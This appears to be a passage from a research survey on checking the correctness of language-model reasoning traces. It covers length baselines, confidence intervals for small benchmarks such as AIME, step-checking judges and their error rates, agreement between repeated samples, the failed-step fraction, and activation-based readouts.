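A cue that passes the within-question comparison may still only reflect the trace's length. A researcher can check this by adding the logarithm of length to the regression, or by comparing traces of similar length for the same question. Nyandwi and colleagues did a rougher check by sorting all traces into five bands by word count, and found a broadly similar ranking of behaviors in each. It helps to report the result both with and without the adjustment, because a model that starts over after a "wait" will write a longer trace, so controlling for length can remove part of what the cue detects.

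The test should also show whether the cue improves predictions of correctness beyond what length alone provides. Devic and colleagues propose length as a standard baseline because it takes no extra work to collect and requires no change to the prompt. The test should compare the AUROC of length alone with the AUROC of length and the cue together, on the same traces.

Length is a harder baseline to beat in some comparisons than in others. In *ReasonOps* (2026), length had an average AUROC of 0.551 when comparing traces for the same problem, and asking the model to reread and judge its own trace did no better, at 0.512. A classifier based on the kinds of reasoning operation in each trace reached 0.723. The paper's description suggests that each problem's traces came from several models. If so, the classifier may have scored higher partly by identifying which traces came from stronger models.

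If a study has only one trace per question, the most important baseline is a predictor given the question but not the trace. A cue must beat this baseline to show that the trace adds information. The success rate of the other attempts at the same question can also serve as a baseline when data are pooled across questions, but it is misleading for comparing attempts at a single question. If four of ten attempts are right, each right attempt has three right answers among the other nine, while each wrong attempt has four, so the baseline ranks every wrong attempt above every right one.

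A cue's ability to separate right answers from wrong ones has to be measured directly, because a change in final accuracy also depends on how the answers are combined. Zhou and colleagues describe five answers to one question, four of which are the same wrong answer. A cue that gives the right answer a score of 2 and each wrong one a score of 1 ranks them perfectly, but the wrong answer still wins a vote weighted by these scores, 4 to 2.

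### What thirty questions can show

Many tests in this field are very small, like the 30-question AIME. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, ran nine models 20 times each with different random seeds and found that accuracy varied with a standard deviation of 5 to 15 points. This much variation makes it hard to interpret the differences of a few points that Gwak and colleagues found between traces on such contests. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues recommend averaging at least ten runs.

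More runs reduce only one kind of uncertainty. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a test as a sample from all the questions that its authors could have asked. With $n$ questions and $K$ answers to each, the variance of the measured accuracy is

$$\text{Var}(\hat{\mu}) = \frac{1}{n}\left(\text{Var}(p_q) + \frac{E[\sigma_q^2]}{K}\right)$$

where $p_q$ is the model's chance of answering question $q$ correctly and $\sigma_q^2$ is the variance of a single answer to it. Extra answers shrink only the second term. Suppose the questions range evenly from impossible to certain, which makes $\text{Var}(p_q)$ equal to 1/12 and the average of $\sigma_q^2$ equal to 1/6. The standard errors are then as follows.

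| Questions | Answers to each | Standard error of accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1 | 9.1 points |
| 30 | 10 | 5.8 points |
| 30 | Unlimited | 5.3 points |
| 300 | 1 | 2.9 points |

Three hundred answers from 300 questions are far more informative than 300 answers from 30 questions. Sampling more answers per question is still useful if the researcher cares only about those 30 questions. It also makes more questions usable for comparing right and wrong traces, since each question needs at least one of each. If a model is right 90% of the time on a question, the chance that all its answers are right is 43% with eight answers but only 19% with 16.

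Few questions may have enough right and wrong attempts to be usable. Bulut had 256 attempts at each of 128 problems, and only 22 problems had enough of both outcomes for the main comparison. Suppose a test of 30 questions has 12 usable ones, with an average within-question AUROC of 0.58 and a standard deviation between questions of 0.15. The 95% interval for the average then runs from about 0.48 to 0.68, which includes 0.5, the AUROC expected from guessing. With 120 usable questions and the same average and spread, it would run from about 0.55 to 0.61.

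An interval that treats every trace as independent will be too narrow. For the 30 questions with ten answers each, it would use a standard error of 2.9 points instead of 5.8. Miller's clustered standard error corrects for this by adding the products of deviations within each group:

$$\text{SE}_{\text{clustered}} = \sqrt{\text{SE}^2 + \frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{q}\sum_{i}\sum_{j\neq i}(y_{qi}-\bar{y})(y_{qj}-\bar{y})}$$

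Here $N$ is the total number of answers, SE is the ordinary standard error, and the answers to each question form a group. If answers to the same question tend to be right or wrong together, the products are mostly positive and the clustered standard error is larger than SE. In Miller's data, each group was a set of related questions, such as several about the same passage. On one reading test, the clustered standard error was about three times the ordinary one. *evalci* (2026) describes a free Python library for these calculations.

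A common way to calculate an interval for AUROC is to resample whole questions. The researcher draws as many questions as the test contains, allowing repeats, keeps all the traces for each one drawn, and recalculates the average. After thousands of repetitions, the middle 95% of the results gives the interval. Zhou and colleagues used this method. In an experiment on choosing the best of 64 traces for 30 AIME problems, Feng and colleagues instead resampled the traces for each problem. Their error bars show how much the results would change with new traces for the same problems, but leave out the uncertainty from having only 30 problems.

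Resampling questions can still understate the uncertainty when a test has few questions. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated tests in which they knew the model's true accuracy. On small tests, confidence intervals based on the normal distribution and on resampling were both too narrow. Even with 100 questions, the normal 95% confidence intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time.

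For accuracy on independent questions, Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval, which adjusts for small samples, or a Bayesian interval. If a model gets 18 of 30 questions right, the Wilson interval runs from 42% to 75%. For grouped questions, only a Bayesian model that included the grouping worked reliably. They did not test AUROC, but resampling is unlikely to work well for AUROC either with only 30 questions.

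### What a flag is worth

A cue with a reliable AUROC can still give mostly false alarms. Suppose a cue flags 70% of wrong answers and also 35% of right ones. If $w$ is the share of all answers that are wrong, the share of flagged answers that are really wrong is

$$\frac{0.70\,w}{0.70\,w + 0.35\,(1-w)}$$

If half of 1,000 answers are wrong, the cue flags 350 wrong answers and 175 right ones, so 67% of its flags are correct. If only a tenth are wrong, it flags 70 wrong answers and 315 right ones, so 18% of its flags are correct. The AUROC is 0.675 in both cases because it doesn't depend on how common wrong answers are.

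In the second case, 95% of the answers without a flag are right, compared with 90% of all answers, so the cue carries some information. But someone who rejected every flagged answer would throw out 315 right answers to catch 70 wrong ones. For half of the flags to be correct, the cue could flag no more than about 8% of right answers. A study that tests a cue on equal numbers of right and wrong answers should also calculate what share of its flags would be correct at the error rate readers will face.

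### New models and new tasks

The last test applies the cue, with its definition and any cutoff unchanged, to models and tasks that had no influence on the choice of cue. Vanhoyweghen and colleagues did part of this when they trained a classifier on one set of questions and tested it on another. Results can vary greatly by subject. *CoRA* (2026) tried to predict correctness from the wording of traces and found many AUROCs between 0.50 and 0.60 on medical and school science questions. One model reached 0.741 on a mathematics test, so testing only mathematics would have made the cue look more reliable than it was.

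The results should include the tests that a cue fails. *ReasonOps* left out BIG-Bench Hard, a set of hard reasoning tasks, partly because its classifier did barely better than chance there. Its average of 0.723 therefore doesn't show how well the method would do on a task chosen in advance.

A model may also have seen the questions in an old test during training. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a review of a training method, reports that some models can complete half of the 2024 AIME problem statements from memory. The review recommends repeating results outside the Qwen family, because even random training rewards can raise the scores of Qwen models. That advice applies to research on cues too, since all six reasoning models in the study by Devic and colleagues derive from Qwen2.5.

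When Feng and colleagues chose the shortest of 64 traces on older competition problems, accuracy for the Qwen models fell to zero, although the same rule usually helped on the newer 2025 AIME. They suspect that Qwen had trained on the older problems. The shortest outputs may also have been failed generations, which would be a reason to inspect the extreme cases before trusting any rule that selects them.

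Because models differ in style, Feng and colleagues estimated the association between each cue and correctness separately for each model, then looked for patterns that recurred across models. On mathematics, spending a larger share of the text on reviewing earlier work was associated with wrong answers for most of their models, but with right answers for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

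## Checks that can replace a reader's impression

A cue that distinguishes right answers from wrong ones across thousands of traces gives only probabilistic evidence about any single answer. Stronger checks include testing the answer directly, checking each step, comparing repeated attempts at the same question, and measuring the model's internal activity. Only a direct test can settle whether the answer is correct.

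### Testing the answer directly

A reader can check an answer without the trace by comparing it with a known result, running a program that tests it, or verifying a formal proof of it. In trace B of the 16/64 example, the model gets 1/4 by striking out the sixes. Dividing 16 by 64 confirms that answer but doesn't show whether the steps were sound.

Comparing an answer with a known result takes care because models wrap their answers in sentences. *Measuring Reasoning Quality in LLMs* (Şenol, Agrawal and Liu, 2026) uses a different rule for each kind of answer. Numbers must agree to within 0.001. A multiple-choice letter counts only after a phrase such as "answer is", since a stray "A" may be the article. Only free-text answers can match by containing the expected words, because a search for "8" would also match "18". If the program can't extract an answer, it marks the response wrong, so a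 few answers marked wrong may only be badly formatted.

When nobody knows the answer, a program can sometimes find it, but the program has to test everything the question asks for. In one of the earlier examples, Qwen3-8B gave 134 as the smallest whole number $m$ for which $m^4+1$ is divisible by $17^2$. A program that tested only divisibility would accept 134, which meets that condition but isn't the smallest number that does. A program that tries 1, 2, 3 and so on would stop at the correct answer, 110.

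Models increasingly write such programs themselves. *VerifierBench* (2026) tested programs written by models to check the work of AI agents. Programs by GPT-6 Astra, a recent OpenAI model, rejected 545 of 1,566 cases that should have passed, or 35%. Claude Opus 4.8's programs rejected 31% of such cases. Some of the faulty programs rejected every case they received.

Programs that check mathematical counterexamples did much better. In *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote a separate program for each theorem, and one of the researchers judged 177 proposed counterexamples by hand. Of the 101 the programs accepted, 99 were valid, and of the 76 they rejected, 74 were invalid. With a sample of this size, the true rate of false acceptance could still be as high as 7%. A counterexample has to meet an exact condition, whereas an agent can often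 complete a task acceptably in several ways. This probably explains much of the difference between the two studies.

A formal proof gives the strongest guarantee. The author writes the theorem and its proof in a language such as Lean, and a program accepts the proof only if every step follows from fixed rules. A person still has to check whether the formal statement matches the question. For example, "$134^4+1$ is divisible by 289" has a valid proof but doesn't answer the question about the smallest $m$. The proof also doesn't verify the prose trace that came before it, which may contain errors that the model later dropped.

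### Step checkers and their scores

Many answers have no such test, and a prose proof has no answer separate from its steps. In these cases, researchers use another model to check the steps, either a process reward model trained to score them or a general language model asked to judge them.

A judge can fail by approving bad work or by rejecting good work. Benchmarks therefore often report the harmonic mean of two rates, which some papers call balanced F1:

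$$\text{Balanced F1} = \frac{2ar}{a+r}$$

Here $a$ is the share of valid work that the judge accepts and $r$ is the share of invalid work that it rejects. A coin toss scores 0.5 on average, and a judge that approves everything scores 0.

In early 2025, step checking worked badly on long traces. He, Li and colleagues had people mark the faulty sections in 1,236 traces, which averaged 4,418 tokens, for *Can Large Language Models Detect Errors in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning?* (2025). The best model judge, GPT-4 Turbo, reached an F1 of 40.8%. F1 combines the share of faulty sections a judge finds with the share of its objections that are right. DeepSeek-R1 scored 36% lower on its own traces than on other models' traces, which is a reason not to rely on a model's review of its own work.

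Later judges are much better, but they still struggle with hard proofs. *AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) collected 888 model-written proofs of university-level theorems, and experts located the errors in them. In the last two columns below, a judge gets credit only if its explanation also agrees with the experts'.

| Judge | Valid proofs accepted | Invalid proofs rejected | Rejected for the right reason | Balanced F1 with reasons |
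|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, highest effort | 78.9% | 73.3% | 55.1% | 64.9 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78.1% | 70.6% | 55.8% | 65.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.0% | 49.0% | 39.1% | 55.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.4% | 37.9% | 35.0% | 51.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 95.2% | 38.7% | 32.0% | 47.9 |

If half of the proofs are valid, a proof that Claude Opus 4.8 approves has only a 61% chance of being valid, while one it rejects has a 91% chance of being invalid. For GPT-5.5, the figures are 75% and 78%. An objection from a lenient judge therefore deserves attention, but its approval is only weak evidence that a proof is valid.

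These proofs are harder to judge than most because Kong and colleagues kept those on which an automatic checker had given inconsistent verdicts. The judges are models from mid-2026, and OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger ones.

### Typical misses

GPT-5.5 accepted 112 invalid proofs. In 74 of them the flaw was a reasoning error, such as an unjustified leap or a false claim, and in 25 it was structural, such as an incomplete argument. It also rejected 95 valid proofs, nearly always because it treated a conventional omission or a choice of notation as an error.

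*Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) gives two examples of unjustified leaps. In one olympiad solution, Gemini 2.5 Pro proved an equality at a single point and then used it as if it held everywhere. In another, Claude Sonnet 4 split a proof into cases and left one out. Seed-OSS-36B, a fairly strong open model acting as the judge, approved both steps. Both read naturally, and to catch the errors the judge had to notice something missing from the text.

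Pandit and colleagues also found that judges that score well on easier problems may not do so on harder ones. For their benchmark, mathematicians graded 1,860 steps from solutions to recent olympiad problems. The process reward model Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B had scored 78.3 for finding the first error on an older benchmark, ProcessBench, but scored 37.3 on the new one. GPT-5 scored 69.7 on the new benchmark. Weaker judges tended to fail by marking nearly every step as correct.

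Judges can also object to sound work, particularly when they read a whole trace. *C2-Faith* (Mittal and Arike, 2026) took 450 solutions in which people had approved every step and replaced one step in each with an illogical one. Three older judges reported an error in 88% to 94% of the altered solutions, but also in 40% to 55% of the originals. They identified the replaced step in only 56% to 68% of the altered solutions. When the researchers instead deleted up to 70% of the steps in the middle of a solution, the judges still gave it an average of about 3 out of 4 for completeness. People also find missing steps harder to detect than contradictions.

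Trained critics often mistake a useful detour for an error. In *GPRM* (Zhang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026), a critic given only the text up to the current step located the first error correctly in 49.2% of cases and marked the wrong step in 37.6%. When the critic was also given the later steps, it marked the wrong step in 15.7% of cases, largely because those steps showed that the solution went on to use the apparent mistake. The paper's larger critic, with 14 billion parameters, averages 75.8 on ProcessBench, which is good for its size, but the same table lists 87.9 for o1-mini, a general OpenAI model from 2024.

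Automated checkers make similar errors in other fields. In *MedPRMBench* (2026), a critic trained on medical reasoning caught 83.8% of the wrong steps but often rejected correct ones. In *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026), a general judge caught 8 of 10 invalid research-level proofs. The two it missed made false mathematical claims that looked rigorous.

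Running a judge several times can help, depending on how the researcher combines the verdicts. If a judge detects a subtle flaw in 30% of independent readings, then across nine readings it will detect the flaw at least once 96% of the time, but in a majority of them only 10% of the time. This may be why Pandit and colleagues gained almost nothing from majority votes among quick readings by gpt-oss-20b, while letting the model reason for longer raised its score from 59.7 to 70.9.

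Kong and colleagues accepted a proof only if a verifier they had trained approved it in all eight readings. This raised the share of invalid proofs rejected from 77% to 85% and lowered the share of valid proofs accepted from 81% to 79%. The test had only 94 proofs, so the gain was just a few proofs. The readings were probably far from independent, since eight independent readings would have changed both rates much more.

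A simpler automatic check looks for contradictions between neighboring sentences. Şenol and colleagues tested such a check on seven models across four benchmarks and found no significant correlation between the rate of contradictions and accuracy. With only 28 pairs of model and benchmark, they could have missed a moderate correlation. But the check could also fail because it flags a model that corrects a mistake in its previous sentence and not one that builds on the mistake.

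### Agreement between repeated samples

Instead of reading one trace more closely, a user can ask the same question several times and compare the answers. Arana, Carandang and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Hesitate*, measure disagreement by the entropy of the final answers:

$$H = -\sum_a \hat{p}(a)\,\ln \hat{p}(a)$$

where $\hat{p}(a)$ is the share of samples that gave answer $a$. Take the problem about Grady's cubes, which has two readings. If three of five samples answer 35 and two answer 22, the shares are 0.6 and 0.4, and $H = 0.6 \times 0.511 + 0.4 \times 0.916$, or about 0.67. A split of four to one gives 0.50, five identical answers give 0, and five different answers give 1.61. This needs no access to the model's probabilities, unlike token entropy.

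Researchers sampled four models (GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5) five times on each of 130 prompts and used the majority answer.

| Five samples | Majority answer right | Majority answer wrong | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| All agreed | 381 | 40 | 90.5% |
| Any disagreement | 38 | 61 | 38.4% |

A user who accepted the unanimous answers and rejected the rest would judge 442 of the 520 answers correctly, or 85.0%, compared with 80.6% for accepting every answer. This is a real advantage, because when a model is usually right, many cues a reader can take from a single trace do worse than accepting every answer.

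Answers were less accurate when even one of the five samples disagreed. Raising the cutoff for $H$ from 0.5 to 0.6 adds only the answers on which four of the five samples agreed. This change raised the share of answers accepted from 81.0% to 94.2% but lowered their accuracy from 90.5% to 84.2%. These figures imply that the added answers were right only about 46% of the time.

The results somewhat overstate how well the method works. On 30 of the prompts, which set rules such as "use no digits", the program recorded only whether each output obeyed the rule, so comparing those records already uses a check of correctness. The AUROC on these prompts was 0.963. It was 0.680 on arithmetic problems and 0.656 on multiple-choice questions, which are better guides to how well agreement works when nobody can check the answers.

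In 40 cases, the model gave the same wrong answer five times. Checking whether answers agree can't detect such errors. Suppose a model simplifies 13/39 by striking out the matching 3s, and so answers 1/9 instead of 1/3, in 90% of its attempts. All five samples will give 1/9 about 59% of the time, and the majority will be wrong 99% of the time. Taking more samples makes a wrong majority even more likely. Asking a different model helps only if it doesn't make the same mistake.

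The samples also have to start from the question, not from a partial trace. Feng and colleagues cut traces off at several points and had the model finish each one eight times. When the cut came near the end of a trace, the eight answers mostly matched each other, whether or not they were correct. Continuations of one trace all build on the conclusions already in it, so their agreement is little evidence that the answer is correct.

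### The share of failed steps

Agreement between attempts is measured from their answers alone, not their traces. Feng and colleagues looked for a property of the traces that would identify the better attempts at a question. They used the within-question comparison from the previous section on mathematics and science questions, with 16 traces per question from each of ten models.

For each trace, Claude 3.7 Sonnet drew a graph with one node per reasoning step and an arrow wherever a later step used an earlier one. It colored successful steps blue and failed attempts pink. The failed-step fraction is

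$$\text{FSF} = \frac{\text{number of failed nodes}}{\text{number of all nodes}}$$

If a trace has 20 steps and 5 of them are in attempts that the model abandoned, the fraction of abandoned steps is 0.25. This fraction was compared with two simpler measures, the length of the trace in characters and its review ratio, which is the share of the text in which the model checks or restates earlier work instead of moving forward. Llama 4 Maverick labeled the passages for the review ratio and agreed with human labels about 90% of the time.

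The failed-step fraction was the most consistent of the three in separating right answers from wrong answers to the same question.

| Measure | Mathematics | Science |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Lower in right answers for most models | Lower for most models |
| Review ratio | Lower for most models, but higher for Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Lower for most models, with weaker effects |
| Failed-step fraction | Lower for all ten models | Lower for all ten models |

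The associations were clearest on the harder mathematics problems. On easier ones, some DeepSeek models did better with longer traces or more review.

The paper shows the size of each correlation on a color scale and marks which ones are statistically significant. The correlations are significant for all ten models, but they may still be too weak for the measure to judge a single trace, because with 2,400 traces a correlation of only 0.04 would count as significant.

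The failed-step fraction helped in choosing among many traces. For each of the 30 problems in the 2025 AIME, the researchers sampled 64 traces per model and kept the one with the lowest fraction. The paper's introduction reports gains of up to 10%, while the results section gives roughly 5 to 13 points over a random choice, where ten points is three problems. Every model also improved on the science questions, and choosing by length or review ratio usually helped less. The comparison leaves out a majority vote, which would require nothing beyond the 64 answers, so it is unclear whether the graphs are worth the extra work.

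Choosing traces with few failed steps would raise accuracy just as much if the failures were only a symptom of an attempt going badly. These gains are therefore not causal evidence that failed steps do harm, although Feng and colleagues describe them that way.

Their other experiment tests causation more directly. They took 80 wrong traces from DeepSeek-R1 and 160 from gpt-oss-120b, cut each one off just after a failed branch, and had the model continue it eight times. They then repeated this once with the branch removed and once with a short summary in its place. The table shows how often the continuations reached the right answer.

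| Model and branch | Branch kept | Branch removed | Summary instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, first failed branch | 20.9% | 29.4% | 28.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1, last failed branch | 9.7% | 23.8% | 22.6% |
| gpt-oss-120b, first failed branch | 28.1% | 36.4% | 29.5% |
| gpt-oss-120b, last failed branch | 16.5% | 27.3% | 25.2% |

Removing a failed branch raised accuracy by 8 to 14 points. The researchers conclude that a failed attempt still biases the model after the model abandons it. This is plausible and fits the finding by Ballon and colleagues that a second model recovers less often when it receives more of a misleading trace. But removing the branch also meant cutting the trace off earlier, and every trace in the experiment had ended in a wrong answer. The experiment did not test whether deleting an equally long stretch of successful steps would also help. It also did not test traces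 that end correctly, where a failed attempt may have ruled out a bad approach.

The position of the first failed step had little or no relation to correctness. This doesn't necessarily conflict with Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi's finding that reversals near the end are a bad sign, because a trace that first fails early can also go wrong near the end, and their figures combine different problems.

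The failed-step fraction has a basic weakness as a replacement for a reader's impression, because another model still has to read the trace. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's graphs always ran as valid code, but that doesn't show that it colored the steps correctly, and the check against human labels covered review passages, not failed steps. The measure did work even though Claude 3.7 Sonnet was among the weaker models at mathematics and didn't have the answers, which is somewhat reassuring.

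A step counts as "failed" if the model abandoned it, whether or not the step was wrong. In the manatee problem, a model that treats "3 more than" as "3 times" can reach its wrong answer without abandoning anything, so its fraction of failed steps would be zero. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that every step in a wrong trace may be marked as successful, even when Claude 3.7 Sonnet can identify the final answer as wrong.

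### Readouts of internal activity

A model may correct an error without writing the correction down. In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) inserted arithmetic mistakes into models' reasoning. In some cases the mistake carried through the whole trace uncorrected, yet the model still gave the right final answer. A step checker would correctly mark such a trace as invalid, but a reader who rejected the answer for that reason would be wrong. The researchers also found a pattern in the model's internal activity that corresponds to this unwritten correction.

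Researchers often look for such patterns as directions in the model's activations, the long lists of numbers that it computes at every token. Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (2026), in *From Stories to Features*, built directions for 1,036 pairs of opposite concepts, such as honesty and deception. For each pair, two language models wrote 1,000 short stories about each side. The direction is the difference between the average activations, and its reading at token $t$ is the cosine of the angle between the direction and the activation $h_t$:

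$$v = \mu_{\text{concept}} - \mu_{\text{opposite}}, \qquad c_t = \cos(h_t, v)$$

A positive reading means that the activation leans toward the concept, and a negative one means that it leans toward the opposite.

They divided traces by Qwen3-8B into 50 equal parts and applied these directions to them. The traces came from the science questions of GPQA Diamond and the mathematics problems of MATH-500. On two directions related to uncertainty, traces that led to right and wrong answers started at similar levels. Those that led to right answers then showed less uncertainty throughout and shifted sharply toward confidence near the end. Those that led to wrong answers showed no such shift and leaned more toward "planning", "slow thinking" and "honest admission of not knowing", which a reader might have taken as good signs.

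This is compatible with the finding by Feng and colleagues that models settle on an answer even when it is wrong, because the two studies measure different things. A model can return the same wrong answer eight times while its activations still resemble those it has when it reads stories about uncertainty.

The curves average over groups of traces, so they don't show how many individual traces the reading would classify correctly. Question difficulty may also explain part of the gap. It did for the activation-based predictor that Bulut rebuilt, which did no better than guessing when comparing attempts at the same problem. Scherbakov and colleagues themselves warn that a strong reading can come from a neighboring concept, and that a single reading doesn't identify a mechanism.

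### Access and cost

| Check | Access needed | Cost | What it leaves undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known result or test program | The answer, and a result or a testable condition | Low once the test exists | Whether the steps are sound and the test covers the whole question |
| Formal proof | A formal statement and proof | High to write, low to check | Whether the statement matches the question |
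| Critic or judge | The full trace | One or more extra model readings, or one for each step | Errors and omissions that the judge misses |
| Agreement between samples | Only the answers | Several times the cost of one answer | Errors that the model repeats |
| Failed-step fraction | Full traces, usually many per question | Generating each trace and having a model draw its graph | Wrong traces with no abandoned attempt |
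| Internal activity | The model's activations | Little per trace after building the directions | Whether a single answer is right |

If a closed model returns only a summary of its reasoning, a customer can still test the answer or compare repeated samples. A judge could check the summary, but another model may have written it, and an error in the original trace might not appear in it.
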